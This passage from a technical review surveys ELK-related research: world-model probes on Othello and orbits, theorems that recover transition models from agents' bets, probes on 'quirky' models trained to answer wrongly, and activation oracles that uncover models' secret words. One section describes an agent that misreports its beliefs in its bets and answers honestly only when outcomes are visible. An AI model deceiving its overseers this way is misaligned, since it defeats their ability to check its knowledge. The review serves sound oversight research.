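Two pairs of sequences share a board, which makes eight comparisons across the four copies. The guesses match in six of them, so R = 6/8 = 0.75. Four pairs have different boards, and their guesses match in 12 of 16 comparisons, so D = 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. A network that based its guesses only on the board would have R = 1. Its D would be 0.5, because two random labels agree half the time.

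Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The natural rescaling is 2R − 1 and 2D, which gives 0.5 for both scores here.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The researchers also applied a version of the test to planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded each body's position at intervals of a week or six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

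In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose labels were weighted sums of these quantities and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

A more familiar quantity is the gravitational force between a planet and its star, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system's planets, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula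 that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the same labels to a simple method that predicts the force from the two labelled points with the most similar true states. The search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times, so the labels were enough for a learner that had the true state.

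The formulas probably change from sample to sample because no short formula fits the network's predictions well. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which is probably too strong. Their appendix shows that each sample is 1,000 random points from the same test set, so there is little reason to expect a different law in each. Under either explanation, the network didn't learn Newton's law, even though the labels were good enough to learn it from.

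They also tested three language models from 2025, all presumably trained on text about Newton's law. The prompt gave each model an orbit and 10 of its 450 force values, with no indication that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other values were poor.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The test also covered Othello and a much simpler world in which something moves along a line of two to five positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares this world to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "left", "right" or "stay". The network sees only the calls. These are the rescaled scores for transformers and for LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time:

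| Network | R, five positions | D, five positions | R, Othello | D, Othello |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The scores were high when the line had few positions and fell as positions were added. In Othello, the trained transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but training hadn't improved either of its scores.

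Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states by which moves are legal next. With five lily pads, the frog can make all three calls from any of the middle three, so a network that did this would confuse those three with one another but not with the end pads. They tested this by calculating D separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the Othello transformer, D was 0.46 for the same-move pairs and 0.63 for the others. The other four designs they tested showed a gap in the same direction in both worlds. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

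The grouping is only partial, since 0.46 is well above zero. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, which could account for some of the gap. The Othello sequences also covered only a small part of the game, since they were 210 ways of reaching a single board in ten moves.

This result is compatible with the evidence that probes can read the whole board from Othello-GPT's internal representation and that editing that representation changes the predicted moves. A network can represent the board and still, when retrained on a few new labels, favour features that were more directly useful for its old task.

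Earlier training on moves did help when the networks were later trained to answer real questions about the board. It raised the transformer's accuracy on which colour has more discs from 75% to 96%, even though it hadn't raised R or D. The paper claims that networks with better scores do better on such questions, and supports this with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, reported without their signs. When recomputed from the paper's tables, the correlations for accuracy are the same size but negative, so networks with better combined scores were less accurate. One outlier, an untrained network, largely accounts for the highest figure, but the correlation is also negative among the five trained networks. R and D describe how a network generalises from 100 arbitrary labels, and the Othello results don't show that they predict much else.

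### Does retraining destroy what it is meant to measure?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor result might be due to the retraining and not to what the network had learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, make this objection and repeat the orbital experiment. They compared several ways of predicting the force on 50 test sets that differed from the training data:

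| Method | Correlation with the true force |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Speed and distance became harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, while mass stayed as easy to read. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, because such narrow data lets a network succeed without relying on the general relationship.

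This is a serious objection to the force-vector test, which used only our solar system. It applies less well to the wrong gravity laws, because that experiment used stars with a range of masses. The comparison in the table may also be slightly unfair, because the linear probe seems to have learned from more varied orbits than the fine-tuned network did, and the researchers chose which layer to probe by its performance on the test sets.

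They also claim to have recovered the inverse-square law from the probe's predictions, but the evidence is thin. Their best formula is 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. In a simpler formula from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. The probe did poorly on Venus, where the correlation fell to about 0.4, and on Uranus, where it misjudged the size of the force by about 70%.

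Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. None of the networks that Internò and colleagues trained could forecast a simulated supernova explosion well, and linear probes on their activations could hardly predict its energy. After fine-tuning on the energy, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.71. The network had learned to predict the energy from the new labels, so this result is little evidence of what it had learned before.

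A probe on frozen activations shows what someone can extract from a network given enough labels, while the inductive bias probe shows, as Vafa and colleagues intended, what a network and its training procedure do together when labels are scarce.

### Ellipses or forces

The original network's design may also have made Newton's law hard to learn. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that sorting coordinates into 7,000 bins hides which bins are close together. The network has to learn this from data, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from its bin representations with an R² of only about 0.86.

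They trained small transformers on simpler orbits without bins, adding noise to the inputs to make long forecasts more stable. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. Two positions are enough in principle, because over a short interval Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the star. In networks that saw two positions, linear probes could read the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. In networks that saw 100, this fell to about 0.9, but probes could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The networks with the longer view also made better forecasts.

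Accurate prediction therefore doesn't determine which description of the world a network represents. A reporter that searched the more accurate network for forces would be using the less natural of the two descriptions.

The near-perfect force readings may be weaker evidence of a world model than they seem. By the equation above, the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three positions, two that the network receives as inputs and one that it outputs. A linear probe might therefore succeed on any accurate network that keeps those positions in its activations, which is the kind of trivial success that the 2025 definition of a world model is meant to exclude. Liu and colleagues also didn't fine-tune their networks on new questions, so they haven't shown that the networks with readable forces would generalise by Newton's law.

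In November 2026, Christou, Kar and colleagues ran such a test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained transformers about as large as the original on 100,000 similar orbits, then fine-tuned each whole network on 25 force labels per orbit. The cosine similarity between the predicted and true force directions averaged 0.34 for the ordinary network. It was 0.54 for a version that used positions relative to the star and also learned to predict how its own activations for each body would change. This was a single training run, and the results varied a lot between orbits.

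Better forecasts didn't guarantee better force predictions. Training the network to also predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut its average forecasting error over five runs from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units. But the extra training didn't improve the force directions it predicted after fine-tuning, which scored 0.29 either way.

Christou and colleagues also tried to read acceleration from frozen activations, but their linear readouts did barely better than always predicting zero. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.91 that Internò and colleagues report. The networks represented positions differently, and Christou's trained on a hundredth as many orbits, but no one has tested whether either difference explains the gap. It isn't yet safe to assume that frozen activations hold a readable force that fine-tuning merely erases.

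### What a reporter would inherit

None of these studies trained a reporter for ELK, so their relevance to ELK is inferred. How a reporter generalizes from its training labels to cases that people can't check would depend on its inductive bias and on how the predictor arranges its activations.

The grouping by legal moves suggests one way this could go wrong. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, just as a real diamond in the vault and a picture of one in front of the lens produce the same images. A reporter that grouped situations by what the camera will show next would give the same answer for the diamond and the picture. It would act as a human simulator, even if the predictor's activations distinguished the two.

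If training the reporter also changes the predictor, it may overwrite the knowledge the reporter is supposed to report, and a correct answer may come from the new labels, as in the supernova example. Freezing the predictor prevents this overwriting and makes correct answers on new kinds of cases better evidence of what the predictor had stored. But freezing doesn't remove the reporter's bias, because many different readouts of the same activations can fit a small set of labels.

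Researchers could measure that bias by adapting the inductive bias probe. They would keep the predictor fixed, train many small reporters on random labels that depend only on the true state, and see which cases the reporters treat alike. The test requires knowing the true state, so it could expose a bad reporter design in Othello but couldn't confirm a good reporter's answers in the vault.

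## Proofs that a capable agent's choices reveal a world model

A mathematical proof can cover every agent that reaches a given level of competence, regardless of how it was built or trained, whereas the results of retraining depend on how a particular network learns. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment behaves. They define a world model as a transition model, which gives the probability p = P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. They give the agent goals and observe only which action it takes, so they don't need access to its activations.

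### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state. It takes a goal as input, so one agent can pursue many goals, and it always chooses the same action for the same history and goal.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen, turning on the dishwasher and returning to the charger. Its depth is the number of steps, here three. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or alert an engineer. If the repair would probably fail, a competent robot alerts the engineer, so its choice is evidence of how likely the repair is to work.

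Real agents are imperfect, so the theorem uses a bound on regret, which measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

P(success with this agent) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success with the best policy)

where δ is its maximum failure rate. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with

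|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The guaranteed error shrinks as the agent becomes more competent or can handle deeper goals.

### Finding a probability from bets

To estimate one transition probability, the algorithm offers the agent a series of bets on how often the transition will happen in N tries. It uses a second action, b, only as a way for the agent to signal its choice:

1. Choose a number k, starting from 1.
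2. Give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can take action a now, then return to state s and take action a there N times, with s′ following at most k times. Or it can take action b now and do the same, with s′ following more than k times.
3. Record the agent's opening action, which commits it to one of the alternatives.
4. Raise k by one and repeat until the agent opens with a. Call this value k*.
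5. Estimate p as (k* − ½) / N.

After the opening action, even the best agent can't influence the number of successes. It can always get back to s, and each try then succeeds with probability p. Its best chance of meeting the "at most k" condition is therefore the binomial probability

F(k) = Σ C(N, r) pʳ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ, summed from r = 0 to k

and its best chance of meeting the other condition is 1 − F(k). A perfect agent switches when F(k) passes one half, which happens near k = pN.

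Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and N is 10. These are the chances of winning each bet:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better opening action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | b |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | b |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | a |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | a |

The agent switches at k = 7, so the algorithm's estimate is 0.65. The proof of the general error bound uses k*/N instead, which gives 0.7. Ten tries can't determine the probability more precisely, because a perfect agent would switch at 7 for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

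An agent with δ = 0.2 must still switch at 7, because the worse bet is too far behind the better one at every k. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take a bet that is only half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. More tries compensate for lower competence. Since N tries require goals of depth 2N + 1, the theorem guarantees these maximum errors for p = 0.7:

| Tries | Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
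| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover from an agent's choices. If a transition has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error bound for a perfect agent over 1,000 tries is about as large as that probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or competence may not need to learn about such transitions. In the vault, these might include the rare accidents that an overseer most wants to ask about.

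### Agents that fail some of the goals

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience and used a simpler set of bets, which compare a run of successes with a run of failures. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the estimates were still fairly good. At the greatest goal depth tested, 600, the average error was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced.

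For the most experienced agents, raising the depth setting from 10 to 50 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.034, but raising it further to 600 hardly helped. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own mistakes, which the algorithm seems to have recovered along with the rest of what they had learned. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent observes each combination about 100 times, so chance alone would put its estimate of a 0.2 probability off by about 0.04.

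However, the researchers built these agents to plan with an explicit model learned from experience. The experiment shows that bets can recover a model that is known to exist, but it did not test how well they would work on a model-free agent.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an overseer cannot use the theorem to reach any desired accuracy by asking about deeper and deeper goals if the agent is imperfect and its choices depend only on the current state and the goal. For any δ below 1, such an agent breaks the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. They propose certifying individual transitions, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on the transition in question.

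Their bets are between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes. In the example above, a perfect agent would first prefer the lower number at r = 7, so the probability must be between 7/11 and 8/11. The midpoint, 0.68, is off by at most 0.045, compared with the earlier guarantee of 0.145. For an agent that is nearly perfect on these bets, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly as 1/N, whereas the general bound shrinks as 1/√N.

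Lu and colleagues' algorithm certifies a transition by checking whether its true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's bets. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed certification. The agent took near-optimal routes to unlock the door but often got stuck in loops on the way to the paper, so certification identified the parts of the maze where the agent could plan reliably. Certification requires the true probabilities, which an engineer can get from a good simulator, so it doesn't help with facts that people can't check.

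### Why immediate goals reveal so little

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices reveal no transition probabilities if the agent is competent only at goals it must achieve with its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the target, but not how likely that is. If all actions have identical effects, for example, every choice is optimal for every immediate goal whether the probability of reaching the target is 0, 0.7 or 1, so no algorithm can work out that probability from the agent's choices.

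The choices can still reveal a ranking, since an optimal agent picks a over b only if a is at least as likely to reach the target. Goals with several steps reveal more because the questioner can use them to compare one transition's probability with a series of different odds.

Most game agents pursue one objective over many steps, which is different from both cases. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much their choices reveal. They consider the goals used by Richens and colleagues unnatural and study an agent that maximises a single reward. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, a policy that is optimal for that reward carries exactly

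|S| log₂ |A| bits

of information about the environment, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. This is also the amount of information needed to write down the policy. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it comes to about 46 bits, whereas a full transition model has 1,900 independent probabilities. Strong play at a single game therefore doesn't imply anything close to a complete transition model, at least by this argument.

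### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes both restrictions.

If the agent chooses randomly, the questioner looks for the point where it becomes more likely to open with a than with b. The proof then requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that flips a coin for every bet always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The bound on the error is also looser, rising from 0.19 to 0.49 at δ = 0.4 in the example with p = 0.7 and ten tries.

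Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the original bets, "at most 7 successes in 10 tries" covers 968 different sequences of successes and failures, and the agent has to handle them all as one goal. The simpler bets involve only two sequences, such as a single failure and a run of successes. If p is 0.7, a single failure has a probability of 0.30, a run of three successes has 0.34, and a run of four has 0.24. A perfect agent would choose the run of three over the single failure, but the single failure over the run of four. Those two choices place p between 0.68 and 0.72.

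The extension to hidden states is less useful than it sounds. Cifuentes's theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The proof works because an agent moving at random will eventually reach s and take action a there as many times as the goal requires, without noticing. Goals have no time limit, so moving at random is as good as any other strategy. The only decision that matters is the opening bet, and the agent needs to know p to get it right.

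This works because the goals refer to the true states, regardless of what the agent observes. Cifuentes points out that an agent optimal only for goals about observations may not need to know the true transition probabilities. For instance, if every state produces the same observation, the agent's choices don't depend on those probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies environments whose states are hidden, using goals about observations. Its results allow the agent to choose randomly and require low regret only on average over the tested bets. In a typical bet, the agent predicts whether a sequence of actions will lead to a certain observation. A yes-or-no bet reveals only which answer is more likely, so it can't distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Nayebi therefore also offers the agent lotteries with known odds. If the agent prefers betting on the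 observation to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, but not to one with an 80% chance, it thinks the observation is roughly 70% to 80% likely. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05.

Nayebi also proves that an agent must remember certain differences between the past events that led to its situation. If its memory is the same after two histories that require opposite, confident bets, it will lose at least one of those bets too often. In the vault, suppose the camera image looks the same whether it shows the diamond or a picture of it. If the agent must predict what a second camera would show, and that camera's image would differ between the two cases, the agent has to distinguish them in memory. If none of the bets depends on the difference, the agent can do well on all of them without representing it.

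Even perfect transition probabilities don't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose each of two keys opens a lock half the time. If the first key fails one day, these probabilities don't determine whether the second would have worked. Nayebi shows that, in general, such outcomes can't be inferred from the bets.

### Betting on the diamond

For ELK, the most useful feature of these proofs is that they don't need a predictor separate from the policy. The questioner can also learn about actions that the agent would normally avoid, because the goal requires the agent to take them. MuZero's learned model was least accurate for such actions, and edits to the Sokoban agent's plan tended to fail when they called for them.

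But few of the agents researchers have looked inside meet the theorem's conditions. The Sokoban agent, whose weights contain part of a transition model, doesn't take different goals as inputs, and it can't undo a push that leaves a box in a corner. The vault also has irreversible events, since a destroyed diamond can't be restored.

The proofs also don't show where the network stores the information, or whether it stores it in one place. An enormous table that lists the right opening action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem. The algorithm could extract every transition probability by comparing the table's entries, although no entry contains a probability and nothing in the table simulates the environment. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The conference version is titled *General agents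 need world models*, but "contain" is closer than "need" to what they proved.

The questioner must already be able to describe the relevant states and include them in goals. Even the small test environment has 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate, and nobody could list all the states of a real building. An overseer may need only a few of these probabilities, such as the probability that the diamond stays in place after a certain action. But the agent must understand "the diamond is in place" in the sense the overseer intends.

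The theorem assumes that the agent has low regret for goals about the true state. In practice, people would have to train the agent to pursue such goals, and they would judge its success by what they could observe. The agent might learn that "the diamond is in place" means "people will conclude that the diamond is in place". Its bets would then reveal the probability that people reach that conclusion, which is what a human simulator would report. To rule this out, people would need a way to reward the agent based on the true state in cases they can't check, which is the original problem of training a reporter.

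### An agent that isn't trying to win the bets

The algorithm can also give wrong answers if the agent understands the goal but doesn't pursue it. Suppose an agent knows that a transition has a probability of 0.7 but wants people to believe it is 0.2. It can open every bet as an honest agent would if the probability were 0.2, switching at k = 2 instead of k = 7, and its choices would look consistent.

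Lu and colleagues prove that for any agent that misses the regret bound on every goal in some set, there is a false model of the environment in which its behaviour on those goals would look competent. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can't tell whether it is competent in the real environment or only in the false one.

Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the algorithm recovers the agent's own beliefs, accurate or not, which is closer to what ELK requires. But this variant assumes that the agent nearly maximises what it believes to be its chance of achieving the stated goal, so it also excludes the deceptive agent.

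Playing out the bets would expose the deception in this example. At k = 2, the agent bets on at most two successes, which has a true probability of 0.2%, so it would almost always lose. This check works only if people can see whether each try succeeded. An agent could bet honestly when people can see the outcomes and misreport the probabilities when they can't, and its record of winning bets would look perfect.

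## Attempts to train a reporter on language model activations

An overseer who can't rely on an agent's answers would want to read its activations as well. To test whether this works, researchers need networks that give wrong answers to questions whose right answers are known. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such networks for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*.

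### Alice and Bob

The experiment used eight open language models and 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, with a separate copy of each model trained on each set. Each copy learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make one particular kind of mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition set, for example, the copy accepts "25 + 31 = 56" when the name is "Alice" but "25 + 31 = 66" when it is "Bob", because the "Bob" rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum. In a geography set, a "Bob" prompt makes the copy place every city east of Greenwich in the Northern Hemisphere.

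The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, with the correct answers as labels, and tested them on Bob's. The network answers Alice's prompts correctly, so a probe could fit the labels by reading either whether a statement is true or what the network is about to output. Only a probe that reads truth would still be right on Bob's prompts.

Each probe's score is the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that its AUROC on Bob's prompts covers, the same method Garg used for Othello. AUROC measures how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. The ceiling is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on the correct answers to Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers to Bob's prompts. The best probe covered 89% of the gap. A score of 100% would mean only that a probe judged Bob's prompts as well as the ceiling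 probe judged Alice's, so the 89% is not the share of answers the best probe got right.

In a harder test that comes closer to ELK, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, which stand for the cases people can check, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. It used contrast pairs, reading the network's activations for each question twice, once with each possible answer attached. On the sets about capitals and authors, the share of the gap it closed was negative, but the floor and ceiling were too close together for this to mean much. On the other sets, the share ranged from 40% for science questions to 92% for hemisphere questions.

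Early layers held little information about the answer. Probes on middle layers kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, but probes on late layers sometimes followed Bob's wrong answers. The network probably works out whether a statement is true first and converts the result into Alice's or Bob's answer later. The last layer still contains the truth, since a probe trained there with correct labels on Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. But training a probe only on Alice's prompts doesn't favor the truth over the upcoming output, and by the last layers both are easy to read. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well on trusted questions as at the best layer. An overseer can apply this rule without any examples of wrong answers.

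They also built an alarm that needs no such examples. It records the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measures how unusual the outputs on a new question are by comparison. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. On three sets where Bob's answers differed little from Alice's, it scored only 0.73 to 0.90, which suggests that it responds to more than the name in the prompt.

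### Looking for truth without labels

All these probes need labels, and ELK is hard because people can't supply them for the cases that matter. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, proposed using logic instead. Write a question out twice, once with the answer "yes" (x⁺) and once with "no" (x⁻). One version is true and the other is false, so the probabilities that a truth probe p gives them should add up to one. The method, called contrast-consistent search, looks for the linear probe with the lowest average value of

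[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, which would satisfy the first term. A probe for falsehood satisfies both terms as well as a probe for truth does, so people still need a few labels to tell which one they have found.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary properties behave this way, not just truth. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every question that mentions a city, and the reverse for all other questions. Its loss would be zero without indicating which answers are true. In their experiments, unsupervised methods tended to find whatever feature was most prominent in the activations. They expect later methods to have the same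 trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates, such as a human observer.

In the hard test on the quirky models, contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Adding questions nobody can label therefore made the method worse, which is a practical weakness because its appeal is that it can train on them. One advantage over the supervised probes was that it rarely switched to following Bob's output. Mallen and colleagues suggest building that resistance into a supervised method.

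### How often do activations hold more than the answer?

Bob's mistakes are artificial, so it's a separate question how often an ordinary model's activations contain a better answer than its output. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the two for GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both old and weak models by now. They either asked the model a question and compared the probabilities of the two answers, or trained a linear probe on its last layer. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

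| Questions | Asking the model | Probe | Weighted average of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

When the probe and the model disagreed, usually one of them was unsure. The model was rarely confident in a wrong answer when the probe was confident in the right one, so the disagreements mostly did not resemble deception, to which earlier researchers had compared them. The exception was the set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many mistakes. The probe and the model sometimes did better on different questions, which is why averaging them helped. The probe also had an unfair advantage because it had learned from labelled examples and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions, its answers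 became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found the cause of one gap between a model's answers and what a probe can read from its activations. They gave a model with 0.6 billion weights 1,200 logical conclusions, half of which followed from the premises, and it answered "yes" to every one. A linear probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for forms of argument that weren't in the probe's training data. The model therefore appeared to have knowledge that its answers didn't show.

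Most of the information the probe found was also available from the model's output scores. The model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", m, was always positive, so the model always answered "yes", but m was usually larger for valid conclusions. On its own, m had an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off from zero to a better value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mainly by lowering m. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe did only slightly better than m (0.989 against 0.980).

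The probe's lead was larger on a task about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and m reached 0.59, while on long paths neither did much better than guessing. When models wrote free-form answers, as in much of the earlier research, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

An overseer who finds apparently hidden knowledge should therefore check the output probabilities first. This check would fail in the quirky models. A floor of 0.53 means that Bob's answers barely separate true statements from false ones on average, so a different cut-off would recover very little. The small model merely had a strong bias towards "yes", whereas training had pushed Bob's output away from the truth, which is the kind of case the vault's overseer has to worry about.

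### A second model that answers questions

Researchers have to train a separate linear probe for each question, whereas the reporter in the vault example takes questions in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained something closer to that reporter in *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), extending an earlier method called LatentQA.

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model with extra training that lets it accept activations as input. Researchers run the original model, called the target, on some text and record its activations v at one layer for one or more tokens. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" As the oracle processes this prompt, the researchers change its own activation h at each placeholder, after the second layer:

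h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This adds the direction of v, rescaled to the length of h. The oracle then writes an answer as usual.

Training used about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a chatbot is following, such as what tone it should take. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. This task needs no human labels because any text supplies the answers. Adding it improved most results, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

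Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle mainly on models with secrets. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. On 20 such models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations, although it had not been trained on activations from any model with a secret. On models that secretly follow encoded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. For two of the three kinds of secret tested, it equalled or beat the best method that used no activations, which had the model continue a message in the user's voice that began with words like "The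 secret is".

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains the reporter as a second persona inside the target model, where it has direct access to the model's internal state.

### Whose knowledge does the decoder report?

A model that answers questions about activations may do so without learning anything about how the target processed its input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two methods that preceded activation oracles: a decoder trained on LatentQA, and an untrained copy of the target. They used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, and compared both methods with a model that saw only the target's input text. These are average accuracies over six kinds of question:

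| Target model | Trained decoder | Untrained copy | Text alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral, 8 billion weights | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations gave no overall advantage, so success on these questions can't show that a decoder reads the target's knowledge. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. A language model given only the reconstruction did about as well as the trained decoder on most kinds of question. The decoder could likewise be recovering the text and then answering from its own general knowledge.

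When they then gave the decoder knowledge that the target lacked, it often made up answers from that knowledge, which revealed nothing useful about the target. This closely resembles a human simulator, since the decoder recovers the observations and answers with its own conclusions instead of the target's.

A fairer test uses facts that only the target has learned. Karvonen and colleagues adapted such a test from Li's team. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracle had learned none of these facts, so correct answers beyond lucky guesses had to come from the activations. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. This is evidence that oracles get information from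 the activations that isn't in the text. But the fine-tuned models themselves were right more than 80% of the time when asked open questions about these people.

### An oracle's confidence

Answers that are right only 14% or 21% of the time could still be useful if the overseer knew when to trust them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of telling when to trust an answer on the secret-word task, using four oracles that were right between 17% and 65% of the time.

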